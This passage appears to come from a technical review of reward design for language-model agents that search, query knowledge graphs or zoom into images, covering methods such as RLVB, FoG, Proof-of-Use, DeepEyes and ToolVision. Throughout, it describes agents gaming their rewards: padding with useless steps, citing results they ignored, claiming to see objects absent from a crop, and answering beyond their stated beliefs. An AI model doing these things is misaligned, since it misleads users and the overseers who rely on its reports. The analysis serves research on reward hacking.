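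Sin and colleagues had each agent write a "belief line" before every action, listing the answers it still considered possible. They looked at the turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line listed several answers. Depending on the model and benchmark, the untrained models answered anyway on 3% to 68% of these turns. After RLVB training, the rate fell to between 0.1% and 2.2%.

The reward doesn't depend on the belief line, but training can still change the line because it changes the probability of the whole turn. When Sin and colleagues compared the agents at the same level of evidence in the same games, the trained agents narrowed their lines to one answer too early less often in all nine combinations, so they hadn't removed the mismatch by writing overconfident lines to fit hasty answers. In the cups, lamps and blocks tasks, 53–83% of the fall in early answers came from acting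 on the line, and the rest came from the more cautious lines.

Rewarding the belief line directly worked less well. In a controlled comparison with Qwen3-VL-4B on HiddenGames, adding a reward for accurate belief lines raised the share that were exactly right from 39% to 57%. Task accuracy barely changed on HiddenGames and fell from 55.5% to 45.8% on RoboQuest. The agent had learned to answer almost whenever its belief line listed a single answer. It did so 95% of the time even when the evidence still allowed several answers, compared with 44% without the extra reward. When Sin and colleagues rewarded only the belief line and not the action, accuracy on RoboQuest was 19.7%, below the untrained model's 34.0%.

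An agent that acts on its stated beliefs is more honest in one respect. If an agent writes "cup 2 or cup 4" and then submits cup 4, it is claiming more than its own stated beliefs justify. RLVB makes this much rarer, which matters to a user who sees only the answer.

But the training mostly taught the agents when to stop. Over all turns, it did not consistently make their belief lines more accurate. On Pro-Worlds the lines were exactly right 5 to 8 points less often, partly because the trained agents spent more time in later, harder positions. RLVB also has no reward for saying "I don't know". On Pro-Worlds, when a trained agent still answered against its belief line, it had nearly always used all 35 moves and could only answer. An honest agent would then say that it was guessing, but nothing in RLVB teaches it to.

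Other work suggests that having information and acting on it are partly separate abilities. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied a 20-billion-parameter model moving through a grid of walls and doors. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still chose to move that way. When the model reasoned before acting, its moves fitted its estimated beliefs better, although those beliefs became less precise. Similarly, RLVB improved the model's use of its beliefs but did not consistently improve the beliefs themselves.

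The mismatch may be smaller in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for both probability estimates and decisions about the same cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. The most capable models' decisions largely followed the beliefs inferred from their estimates, while weaker models' decisions followed them much less closely. Sin and colleagues trained only models with 4 or 8 billion parameters, so their method might have less of this mismatch to correct in a larger model. The RoboQuest failures show that strong models still stop too early, but not whether those models were confident that the question was settled.

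### Steps that bring no evidence

RLVB penalises an early answer far more than a wasted step. In the cups example, guessing loses the agent about 7.4 points, while a step that reveals nothing loses it only 0.2 in most tasks and 0.5 in MineSweeper. An agent can therefore avoid the large penalty by taking a useless step instead. In the paper's appendix, the teacher answers with certainty once only one answer remains, which would make the penalty for any further step very large, but the paper's account of the results assumes the small penalty.

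Qwen3.5-4B learned to take wasted steps, such as turning on the spot, while searching for the key. The training rules allowed this because they reinforce an action only if its score is within 3.0 points of the best one, and a wasted step easily falls within that margin. The teacher's scores also account for how often the agent misreads its evidence. If the agent is often wrong, answering has a low value and the teacher itself scores further steps higher.

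The problem was worse in a version of RLVB that played new training games before every update instead of reusing a large batch. With Qwen3-VL-4B, training games grew from about 5 turns to about 20 as the agent answered less and less often. In tests, it gave no answer in half of its HiddenGames attempts, compared with 18% for ordinary RLVB. In the search for the key, 89 of 100 attempts used all 64 turns without ruling out any of the three possible rooms. In the cups, lamps and blocks tasks, the agent had enough evidence to answer in all 63 attempts that it left unanswered. This resembles the abstention collapse seen in search agents, except that this agent keeps working instead of saying that it doesn't know.

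One remedy is to charge more for empty steps. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains chat assistants to ask users for missing information, gives a question that brings no progress the average estimated value of the questions at that point, minus a penalty. Sin and colleagues tested three changes together on Qwen3.5-4B:

- The teacher assumes that the agent reads its evidence correctly, so the agent's mistakes no longer make delay look worthwhile.
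- A step expected to bring no evidence scores at least 3.5 points below the best action, unless it is one of the teacher's own best steps. This puts it outside the range that training reinforces.
- If none of the agent's sampled turns is acceptable, the teacher's turn serves as an example to learn from.

| Result for Qwen3.5-4B | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 48.5 → 50.0 | 32.1 → 31.9 | 54.0 → 56.9 |
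| Steps that added evidence (%) | 21.2 → 28.0 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 21.3 → 21.9 |
| Attempts without an answer (%) | 19.3 → 15.1 | 11.6 → 6.0 | 7.1 → 5.6 |

The agent wasted fewer steps on the games it had trained on, but the share of useful steps hardly changed on the other two benchmarks. Only the gain in accuracy on RoboQuest was statistically significant. The agent also left fewer attempts unanswered on all three. Because Sin and colleagues introduced the changes together, the results don't show which of them helped. They also didn't test the changes on the version that played new games before every update, where the agent wasted the most steps.

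## Paying for the evidence behind an answer

RLVB needs a program that can list every possible answer, so it can't handle most questions about the real world. Checking for particular evidence is easier. If a designer builds a question from known facts, a program can record which of those facts the agent looks up. EchoSpec checks whether the agent found one labelled passage, and reduces the reward for a correct answer if it didn't. Other methods reward the agent for every fact it finds that leads to the answer, or try to check whether it used what it found.

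### Correct, reached and supported

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Clearing the FoG*, train agents to query a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples. A triple links two things by a relation. For example, one triple links Kenya Airways to Jomo Kenyatta International Airport by the relation "airline hub". Their method, FoG, distinguishes three levels:

- An answer is correct if it matches the reference answer.
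- It is reached if the reference answer appeared in the results of the agent's queries.
- It is supported if the triples that the agent retrieved are enough to derive it.

One question asks which airline flies the Embraer 195 and has its hub at an airport named after Margaret Kenyatta's father. The answer depends on four facts: who her father was, which airport is named after him, which airline has its hub there, and whether that airline flies the aircraft. Sun and colleagues compare three agents that all answered "Kenya Airways". ToG, an older agent without special training, found only that the father was Jomo Kenyatta, so its answer was correct but its evidence did not lead to it. PoG, also untrained, found that Kenya Airways flies the Embraer 195 and stopped, so its evidence led to the answer but was not enough to support it. The FoG agent ran nine queries and found all four facts.

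FoG's reward has four parts. The agent earns up to 0.7 points for its answer, 0.3 if the graph returned the reference answer, up to 0.5 for valid steps, and up to 1 for evidence coverage, which is the share of the question's supporting triples that the agent retrieved. The table applies this reward to the Kenya question, assuming that every step is valid.

| Attempt | Evidence coverage | Reward |
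|---|---|---|
| Finds the father, answers correctly (ToG) | 25% | 1.45 |
| Finds the aircraft, answers correctly (PoG) | 25% | 1.75 |
| Finds all four facts, answers correctly (FoG) | 100% | 2.50 |
| Finds all four facts, answers wrongly | 100% | 1.80 |

A correct answer earns its 0.7 points even without evidence, but the attempt earns less in total than it would with evidence. A wrong answer after a complete search earns slightly more than PoG's correct answer. The reward deducts nothing for an error and gives no points for abstaining, so an agent that can't find the evidence still does better to guess.

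### Writing the question and its evidence together

Recovering the evidence for an existing question takes a lot of work, because it involves searching the graph for paths to the answer and checking each one. Sun and colleagues instead build a list of the evidence as they write the question. A language model, Kimi-K2, first writes a simple question from a triple, such as which airline has its hub at Jomo Kenyatta International Airport. It then replaces the airport's name with a description, "the airport named after Jomo Kenyatta", and adds the corresponding triple to the list. It could next replace "Jomo Kenyatta" with "Margaret Kenyatta's father". The answer stays the same, and the listed triples are always enough to derive it.

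A program then runs each question as a database query. It discards questions with too many valid answers, and questions whose answer is just as specific when one clue is removed. Without the second check, the agent would lose reward for skipping a fact it didn't need. The Kenya question would probably fail that check, since the graph seems to list only one airline with a hub at that airport. Of 20,000 starting points, 6,588 produced a usable question. In an audit of 200 candidates, the check missed an unnecessary clue in 1.5%.

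During training, the program rewards each supporting triple once, at the step that first retrieves it. When Sun and colleagues rewarded every retrieval instead, the agent learned to fetch supporting triples it already had. These repeats made up 29.4% of its queries, compared with 8.6% under the normal rule, and coverage fell from 58.6% to 52.2%. Assigning all the reward for coverage to the final step also lowered coverage, to 54.3%, because useful queries then received no more reward than useless ones.

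### What the proof covers

Sun and colleagues prove that only supported answers can earn the maximum reward of 2.5 points. Each part of the reward has its own maximum, so an attempt can reach 2.5 points only with full coverage of the listed triples. Those triples are enough to derive the answer, even if the agent also retrieves others. Without the coverage reward, PoG's shortcut would earn as much as the full search.

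The proof assumes that the agent can collect all the triples within its limit of ten turns. It describes the best possible attempt and doesn't guarantee that training will find it, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that a different set of facts may establish the same answer. An agent that found such a set would earn less than the maximum reward even though its answer was supported.

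The proof also differs from the training in how it counts rewards. It adds up the rewards for a whole attempt, but training scores each turn separately, by adding the reward for the outcome to whatever that turn earned. In the Kenya example, the four queries that found a fact would score 1.75 each. The five that only looked up which relations exist would score 1.5 each, as would the final answer, however much evidence was missing. So if both choices lead to a correct answer, stopping early scores lower than making another query only if that query immediately finds a new fact.

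### Does the evidence reward work?

The agents retrieved more evidence. Sun and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that differed only in their rewards, with three random seeds each, and tested them on two question sets, GTSQA and WikiWebQuestions. GTSQA includes supporting triples. For WikiWebQuestions, a language model selected them, and it agreed with human annotators on 93% of a sample of 200 paths.

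| Training | WikiWebQuestions: F1 | Coverage (%) | GTSQA: F1 | Coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 60.0 | 70.6 | 44.7 | 49.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no evidence reward | 63.9 | 72.9 | 46.0 | 51.4 |
| A language model judges the reasoning instead | 65.0 | 74.1 | 46.9 | 53.4 |
| Full FoG | 66.4 | 78.3 | 48.7 | 58.6 |

Without the evidence reward, reinforcement learning improved the answers but barely changed how much evidence the agent collected. Adding the reward raised evidence coverage by 5.4 and 7.2 points, many times the variation between seeds. The judge that scored the reasoning process produced less than a third of that gain, perhaps because plausible reasoning doesn't require complete evidence.

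Coverage is an average over questions, however, and Sun and colleagues don't report how often the agent retrieved every supporting triple, so we don't know how many of its answers were supported. The agent also failed to use some of what it found. On GTSQA, its queries returned a correct answer for 65.3% of questions, but it gave one for only 50.5%.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with agents that search text. They labelled the passages needed for each step of 14,000 training questions and rewarded a Qwen3-4B model for retrieving them. One question asks for the dynasty of the father of a Burmese king who reigned from 1171 to 1174. A search returned passages that identified the king and the father's dynasty, but none that linked the two men, so its coverage of the needed evidence was two thirds.

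Average F1 on seven question sets rose from 51.3 to 54.3. On 1,200 held-out questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, and the number with complete coverage rose from 142 to 167. But when the old and new agents had retrieved the same share of the evidence, the new agent's answers weren't consistently better. The reward seems to have taught the agent to find more evidence, but there is little sign that it learned to use the evidence better.

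### Should a wrong answer earn anything for its evidence?

FoG and the method from Huang and colleagues reward evidence even when the answer is wrong. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) rewards it only when the answer is right. A correct answer earns 0.7 points, plus up to 0.3 for the evidence, and a wrong one earns nothing. The agents browse the web and cite pages in their final answers. A language model checks whether an answer names each person or thing that the question only describes, whether the cited pages support each clue, and whether the supported clues connect to the answer. In each group of attempts, the one with the best evidence gets the full 0.3 points if its answer is correct, even if its evidence is incomplete.

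Training on correctness alone made the evidence worse. On a set of hard browsing questions with about ten clues each, the number of clues that passed all the checks fell from 4.5 to 4.0, whereas training with the evidence reward raised it to 5.2. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check for connections, the agent learned to satisfy clues with people or things unrelated to its answer, and the accuracy of their 4-billion-parameter agent on the BrowseComp benchmark fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

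Accuracy fell further, to 13.3%, when Zhang and colleagues also rewarded evidence in wrong attempts. They explain that early in training, many groups contain few correct answers, or many attempts that run too long and score 0. A wrong answer with good citations then scores above the group's average, so training reinforces it.

FoG partly avoids this problem by crediting the query that found the fact rather than the whole attempt. When Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches, adding the credit to the whole attempt's score raised F1 to 52.6, while giving it to individual queries raised it to 54.3. When they shuffled the credit among queries from different attempts, F1 was 52.2, so much of the benefit came from crediting the right query. But their whole-attempt version still did slightly better than no evidence reward, even though it also rewarded attempts that ended in wrong answers.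 The damage that Zhang and colleagues saw may therefore depend on the details of their training.

### Tool-call hacking

An agent can retrieve good evidence and then ignore it. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang et al., 2025) describes an extreme version, called tool-call hacking, in which the agent earns a high reward by making valid tool calls and answering correctly, while its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. The paper limits the term to retrieval tools. When an agent runs code, the effect of the result is usually easy to see, but an agent can mention a search result without using it.

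They give two signs of tool-call hacking. The first is that the agent settles on one tool or a fixed pattern of calls, whatever the question. Ma and colleagues retrained an earlier research agent, DeepResearcher, with more tools and a reward for correct answers in a valid format. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. Such a preference is weak evidence of hacking on its own, because an agent might prefer one tool for good reasons.

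The second, more direct sign is that the agent's reasoning or answer stays the same when someone changes the tool's results in a way that should matter. In one test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a result with the word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and moved on to the next step.

### Three checks on the use of evidence

Proof-of-Use, a training method, gives every search result an identification number. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, which ones it is relying on. Each statement receives a citation reward of +1 if it has the right format, is consistent and cites results that exist, and −1 otherwise. The method averages these rewards over the attempt.

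The citation reward doesn't depend on whether a cited passage supports anything. An agent could earn it by citing a passage at random, or by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing.

A second reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent called the results helpful, the program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and recalculates the probability that the agent would say "yes". The reward is the size of the fall in that probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 gives a reward of 0.7. If the agent called the results unhelpful, the program instead inserts a passage that sounds relevant, and the reward is the rise in the probability of "yes". In the main experiments, the program runs this test on one step per attempt.

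This comes closer to testing dependence, but it tests only the agent's verdict. The program doesn't let the agent continue with the altered evidence, so the test doesn't show whether the answer would change. An agent could learn to recognise passages on the right topic, adjust its verdict accordingly and still answer from memory. The inserted passages may also be false, and the agent gets the same reward for judging a false one helpful as for judging a true one helpful.

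The choice of replacement text matters for such tests. *Proof-of-Use* changes the content of the results but keeps their structure. *IG-Search* (2026), which rewards each search by comparing the retrieved documents with substitutes, gives a reason to keep the structure. Its agent averaged 43.0% exact match on seven question sets when the substitutes were random documents, but 40.3% when the comparison removed the documents without replacing them. Removing them also shortens the text, which biases the comparison.

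The third reward is for the answer itself. Early in training, it depends mostly on support, meaning how well the cited evidence backs the answer according to a language model. As the agent gets more answers right, the weight shifts towards correctness:

answer reward = α × support + (1 − α) × correctness,

where α falls as the agent's recent accuracy rises. Ma and colleagues do this because correct answers are rare at first, while support gives the agent something to learn from sooner. The total reward is the average of the three parts. An agent that answers without using a tool gets nothing for citations, the altered-evidence test or support, but can still earn the part for correctness.

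The table shows the totals for α = 0.8 and α = 0.2 if every attempt that uses a tool earns 1 for its citations and 0.5 on the altered-evidence test.

| Attempt | Early in training (α = 0.8) | Later (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with support | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Right, without support | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Wrong, with support | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Right, without using a tool | 0.07 | 0.27 |

Early in training, an agent earns more for a wrong answer that matches its evidence than for a right answer that doesn't. This is reasonable if a misleading page caused the error, but it also rewards the agent for accepting whatever page it finds. Later, the agent earns nearly as much for a lucky guess with valid but irrelevant citations as for a supported answer. At both stages, it has little reason to answer directly, even when it reliably knows the answer.

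### Results of Proof-of-Use

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two multi-hop question sets and tested it on those and five others. The trained agent had the highest accuracy on all seven when a language model judged the answers. It also beat the retrained DeepResearcher, which had the same tools, on judged accuracy and F1 on every set.

Proof-of-Use led other agents less consistently on F1 than on judged correctness. It came second to Search-R1 on HotpotQA (54.9 against 55.9), and to the original DeepResearcher on TriviaQA (77.6 against 78.4) and Bamboogle (69.5 against 71.0). On Natural Questions, it led Search-R1 by only 0.1 points. Proof-of-Use trains on judged correctness, which may be one reason for the difference.

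Adding an irrelevant tool also lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's score less than DeepResearcher's. In a test by Ma and colleagues on biomedical questions, the Proof-of-Use agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

It is harder to tell how much each part of the reward contributed. The Proof-of-Use agent was first trained on examples from GPT-5 (a cold start), and the retrained DeepResearcher was not. The cold start alone produced a weak agent, with a judged accuracy of 45.5% on HotpotQA compared with 67.2% after full training, but it may have made reinforcement learning more effective.

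Ma and colleagues also compared training under different rewards. Without the support reward, training was unstable and often collapsed. With a fixed mix of the support and correctness rewards, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. Altering the evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result.

None of these experiments measures how often the agent's answers depend on its evidence. The closest test replaced a result with the word "content", which the Proof-of-Use agent marked as unhelpful before deciding to try another tool. Ma and colleagues print one example and say they consistently saw the same pattern, but they give no rate. The better answers and more even use of tools are encouraging, but an agent could achieve both and still ignore some of what it retrieves.

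### Checking the reasoning between searches

In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu and colleagues (2025) check whether each of an agent's search queries follows from the written reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the final answer follows from the last piece of reasoning. Search-R1 would have failed the second check when it wrote that it had "found out" which actors starred in *The Wild Bunch*, although the printed passage mentioned neither.

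The table shows their scores on HotpotQA for agents with 7 billion parameters. A language model performed the first two checks. For the third, a program searched the last piece of reasoning for the answer's exact words.

| Agent | Exact match (%) | Query follows from reasoning (%) | Reasoning uses results (%) | Answer follows from reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
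| Search-R1 with an added format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA, another search agent | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

Exact match is a poor guide to the other scores. Adding a reward for correct formatting left Search-R1's accuracy almost unchanged but more than halved the share of reasoning that used the search results. Xu and colleagues found that this version often issued its next query without discussing what it had just read. It also tended to keep searching until it hit the limit and had to answer.

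They then added small rewards for the second and third checks to Search-R1's training. A correct answer still earned 1 point, while reasoning that used the results earned at most 0.05 and an answer that followed from the reasoning earned 0.02. The most accurate version used only the first of these extra rewards. Across seven question sets, the share of reasoning that used the results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and exact match rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The share rose from 76.2% to 93.3% on Natural Questions, but only from 34.9% to 35.4% on one of the multi-hop sets.

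Timing also mattered: in these runs, the extra reward began only after the first pass through the training data. When it applied from the start, the share reached 76.6%, but exact match was 43.3%. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking. It may be, but accuracy was no lower than in the original Search-R1, and the reward was meant to raise the score on the check.

Xu and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter model to reward the reasoning during training and to measure it afterwards, so it would take an independent judge to tell whether the reasoning had really improved. The model's judgments matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples, but an agent trained on its rewards may learn to exploit its mistakes. The same doubt applies to the gain from 60.8% to 69.7%.

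The third check is even weaker, because a guess passes if the agent writes it down before submitting it. The agent that never found the director of *Winds of the Pampas* could pass by writing "Shanghai, China" in its reasoning and then submitting that answer.

### Found, cited or used

FoG checks that the agent retrieved particular facts. The citation reward in *Proof-of-Use* checks that the agent cited real results, and the judges used by Ma and Zhang and their colleagues also check whether the cited text supports the answer. An agent might cite everything to satisfy such a judge, so *To Answer or to Abstain* deducts points for irrelevant citations, and Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 pages. These rewards are all harder to earn than one for merely calling a tool, but an agent can earn any of them without basing its answer on the evidence.

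*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes how this happens with citations. A model that already knows the answer can write it down, then look through the passages and attach one that fits. The citation is correct, but the model didn't use the passage to reach its answer. Similarly, a FoG agent might recall "Kenya Airways" and then collect the four facts because each one earns a reward.

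A user who wants to check an answer may not mind if the agent retrieved evidence but answered from memory, because the user can still read the evidence. But if its memory is wrong or out of date, the agent may repeat the mistake even after retrieving a page that corrects it.

The best way to find out whether an answer depends on the evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Yang and colleagues do this when training EchoSpec by editing the primary passage. The agent has to make a new attempt with the altered evidence, which takes more computation than the single calculation in *Proof-of-Use*, but this method rewards the agent for an answer that follows the source.

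The same approach can test agents that act on what they find. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) withheld decisive evidence from tool-using agents and found that they sometimes acted anyway. The agents responded more when the person making the request contradicted the evidence than when the evidence was missing.

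## Bonuses for correct answers that used a tool

Checking whether an agent relied on its evidence takes labelled facts, a judge or a second attempt. A cheaper rule pays extra whenever the agent called a tool and answered correctly. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, used this rule to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to zoom in on details. The model can answer at once, or it can give the coordinates of a region and get back an enlarged crop, up to six times. Its reward is

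answer reward + format reward + tool bonus,

and it gets the bonus only if the answer is correct and it zoomed in at least once.

The paper gives no numerical weights for the three parts. A DeepEyes example in redai-infra's documentation sets the tool signal to 1 for a correct answer with a tool call and 0 otherwise, then combines it with the other signals.

### What the bonus makes profitable

Suppose a correct answer and the bonus are worth one point each. A model that is right 90% of the time without zooming averages 0.9 points by answering directly. If zooming cuts its accuracy to 50%, it averages 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 points by zooming, so the less accurate method gets the higher reward.

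With a bonus of b, zooming pays when

accuracy with the tool × (1 + b) > accuracy without it.

When the bonus b is 1, using a tool raises the model's expected reward even if it cuts accuracy by almost half, but when b is 0.1, the model has to keep about 91% of the accuracy it has without the tool.

Zheng and colleagues write that giving the bonus only when the answer is correct discourages unnecessary actions. A zoom that ends in a wrong answer no longer earns the bonus, but a pointless zoom before a correct answer still earns it in full.

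GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cancel the size of a bonus, as it can with a penalty. Suppose the model answers an easy question correctly in all eight attempts and zooms in four of them. Those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whether the bonus is 0.1 or 1. As the model improves, more groups follow this pattern, so training increasingly pushes it to zoom on questions it can already answer without zooming.

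### Why designers add it

Zheng and colleagues added the bonus because their model tended not to zoom in. The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks of questions about small details in large images.

| Training | V* (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| Tool available, no bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for zooming, right or wrong | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
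| Bonus for zooming only if right | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| No tool, reasoning in text only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. But that can't explain most of its poor result on HR-Bench 4K, where it scored 22 points below the model that never had the tool. Something else probably went wrong in that run, which makes it a poor measure of what the bonus adds.

The last row raises just as much doubt about whether the bonus helps. Training without any tool produced nearly all of the improvement on V* and all of it on HR-Bench 4K. The model trained to zoom did much better only on HR-Bench 8K, which has the largest images.

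### Separating the tool from the model

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured how much of the improvement from training comes from the tool. (They are not the group that wrote *Proof-of-Use*.) They trained two models on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correctness. Qwen3-VL-8B had already learned to crop and zoom beforehand, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had not.

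They tested each saved version of a model twice on six benchmarks, once with the tool and once without. Accuracy without the tool measures the model's own ability, and the difference between the two scores is the tool's net effect. They then compared the answers question by question and split that effect into four parts:

- gains from calls, where the model fails alone but succeeds after calling the tool
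- harm from calls, where it succeeds alone but fails after calling the tool
- gains without a call, where it succeeds only when the prompt describes the tool, although it doesn't use it
- harm without a call, where the description alone is followed by a new error.

The net effect is the two gains minus the two harms.

| Average over six benchmarks, before → after training | Qwen2.5-VL (%) | Qwen3-VL (%) |
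|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4 → 63.4 | 53.0 → 69.3 |
| Accuracy with the tool | 41.9 → 65.4 | 61.2 → 74.2 |
| Success after a call, on questions it fails alone | 9.7 → 13.2 | 41.1 → 36.6 |
| Failure after a call, on questions it gets right alone | 39.8 → 4.4 | 15.7 → 6.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose by 23 points with the tool, but it also rose by 15 points without it. Qwen3-VL improved faster without the tool than with it, so the tool's benefit shrank from about 8 points to 5. The biggest change in how the models used the tool was that it caused fewer errors on questions they could answer without it.

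The success rates in the third row are harder to interpret, because as a model improves, the questions it still fails are the more difficult ones. Calls became much more successful on the questions the model failed at the start, but only slightly more successful on those it still couldn't answer alone after training.

Ma and colleagues also compared this training with two variants, one that removed the tool during training and one that added 0.1 points for a correct answer with a tool call. Training without the tool produced about the same tool-free accuracy as training with it. After training without the tool, Qwen2.5-VL made almost no useful or harmful calls when it was given the tool for testing.

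The bonus made Qwen2.5-VL call the tool much more often, both on questions it had got wrong without the tool and on those it had got right. As a result, tool calls corrected more wrong answers but also turned more right answers wrong. A call on a question it had got wrong was only modestly more likely to correct the answer. Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool, behaved much the same under all three kinds of training.

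Ma and colleagues inspected 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL, trained on correctness alone, had answered wrongly without zooming in, and judged that it should have zoomed on 82 of them. They also inspected 99 failures in which it had zoomed. In 52 the crop was wrong, and in 37 the crop showed what the model needed but it still answered wrongly. Rewarding zoom calls addresses the missed opportunities, but it doesn't teach the model where to look or how to interpret what it finds.

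### Paying where tools helped

*ToolVision* (Mao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sets the bonus separately for each question. Its model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, writes code to crop or rotate images, read text, find and count objects, or estimate depth. After a cold start, the model attempts each question 16 times without tools. If it gets eight or fewer right, it makes eight more attempts with optional tools. The results determine the question's bonus, which stays the same throughout reinforcement learning.

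| Result before reinforcement learning | Bonus |
|---|---|
| At least two correct attempts with a tool call, and at most one without, when tools are available | 0.5 |
| Exactly one correct attempt with a tool call | 0.2 |
| 9 to 15 of 16 attempts correct with tools disabled | 0 |

Mao and colleagues leave out questions that the model always solves without tools, and hard questions on which tools show no clear benefit. The model earns the bonus only if it answers correctly and all its tool calls run successfully.

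This removes the reward for needless calls on questions the model usually gets right. However, the test for whether tools help is loose. Suppose the model answers a question correctly in 8 of 16 attempts without tools and in 3 of 8 attempts with tools available, and that it used a tool in two of those three correct attempts. The question qualifies for the largest bonus even though accuracy was lower with tools available (37.5%) than without them (50%). Because the bonuses are fixed, the model also continues to earn them after it has learned to answer without tools.

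When Mao and colleagues used a correctness-only reward, tool calls fell to zero while the total reward kept rising. With a bonus of 0.2 on every question, the model performed more pointless operations, such as redisplaying the unchanged image, and its average accuracy on seven benchmarks was lower than with the question-specific bonuses. This result favours their method, but the two versions differ in the size of the bonus as well as in which questions it applies to.

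### Paying for a longer search

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, reward the number of calls. Their agent searches the live web, where a reasonable query can miss the evidence because a page uses another name for the same thing. It may need many attempts to find the right wording. A language model grades the answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the answer reward is 0.9 times the grade. The search bonus is

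min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15) × answer reward.

The bonus reaches its cap at 30 calls, where it adds 15% to the answer reward. A wrong answer gets no bonus, however long the search. An answer graded 0.75 gets at most 0.78 points, while a fully correct answer gets 0.9 without any calls, so extra searching can't make up for a worse answer.

The cap limits the reward but not necessarily its effect on training, because Nong and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt in a group is fully correct, half with 10 calls and half with 20, training favours the longer searches as strongly as it would under a much larger bonus.

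The trained agent, based on Qwen3.5-9B, was 8.7, 3.9 and 2.1 percentage points more accurate than the original model on three search benchmarks. Nong and colleagues also gave it more room for text and removed old search results from its working context. Their main reported ablations concern those two changes, so the gains can't be credited to the bonus.

### Should a correct answer without a tool earn less?

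Wang and colleagues' VideoGym instead deducts 0.2 points from correct answers given without retrieval. This affects the choice of whether to use a tool in the same way as a 25% bonus for using one. The table compares the rewards by how much a tool can lower accuracy before the agent would earn more, on average, without it. It leaves out format rewards, penalties for tool calls and VideoGym's separate bonus for evidence.

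| Reward | Share of direct accuracy that the tool must preserve |
|---|---|
| DeepEyes, if answer and bonus have equal weight | 50% |
| ToolVision, bonus of 0.5 | 67% |
| VideoGym | 80% |
| ToolVision, bonus of 0.2 | 83% |
| LexiHorizon, 30 calls | 87% |
| Bonus of 0.1 in the vision tool-use study | 91% |

The argument for giving a smaller reward to correct answers that didn't use a tool is that a user can't check an answer the agent remembered or guessed. VideoGym's questions are multiple choice, so a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Looking things up also gives the agent a chance to correct its memory.

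The argument against these bonuses is that the agent learns to search for what it already knows. VideoGym's agent may also search for what it can already see, because it starts with a set of frames from the video. Annotators found that for 96 of 160 test questions, those frames were insufficient but the tools could supply the evidence. The agent could have answered some of the others from the opening frames. Wang and colleagues accept such answers as supported when they evaluate the agent, but still deduct the 0.2 points during training.

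A search also doesn't make an answer checkable. Wang and colleagues describe a failure in which the agent searched for something that did not appear in the video and got no results. It treated the lack of results as evidence for the most plausible-sounding wrong option. If that option had been right, the agent would have avoided the deduction because it had searched, even though it found nothing. The evidence bonus, worth up to 0.3 points, addresses this better because it depends on how many searches return material that matches the correct option.

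No experiment isolates VideoGym's deduction, and removing EchoSpec's much larger discount made little difference to that agent's behaviour.

### Rewarding the opposite choice

*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the DeepEyes training and tested whether the model used the content of its crops, by replacing the first one with a random crop that did not contain the object in question. The model reported seeing the object in 51.7% of these crops at the start of training and in all of them by the end. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. The model was zooming on questions it could increasingly answer without zooming, and describing the object it was asked about even when the crop did not show it. This resembles the tool-call hacking seen in search agents.

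Zhao and colleagues blame training questions that don't require a zoom. They therefore train the model only on questions where seeing the right crop improves its accuracy, and they recheck this as the model changes. They also add a bonus for correct answers *without* the tool, but only on questions where the model's attempts are accurate enough overall and enough of them succeed without zooming. Training starts with 1,000 examples of good zooming, answering directly, recovering from a bad crop and recognising unanswerable questions.

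| Version | Attempts that zoomed, end of training (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) | Recognised whether the crop held the object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question selection and bonus for not zooming | 88.8 | 77.3 | 94.5 |
| Question selection only | 99.4 | 74.8 | 92.6 |
| Bonus for not zooming only | Under 1 | 71.5 | Not reported |
| Neither | 98.3 | 71.9 | 91.9 |

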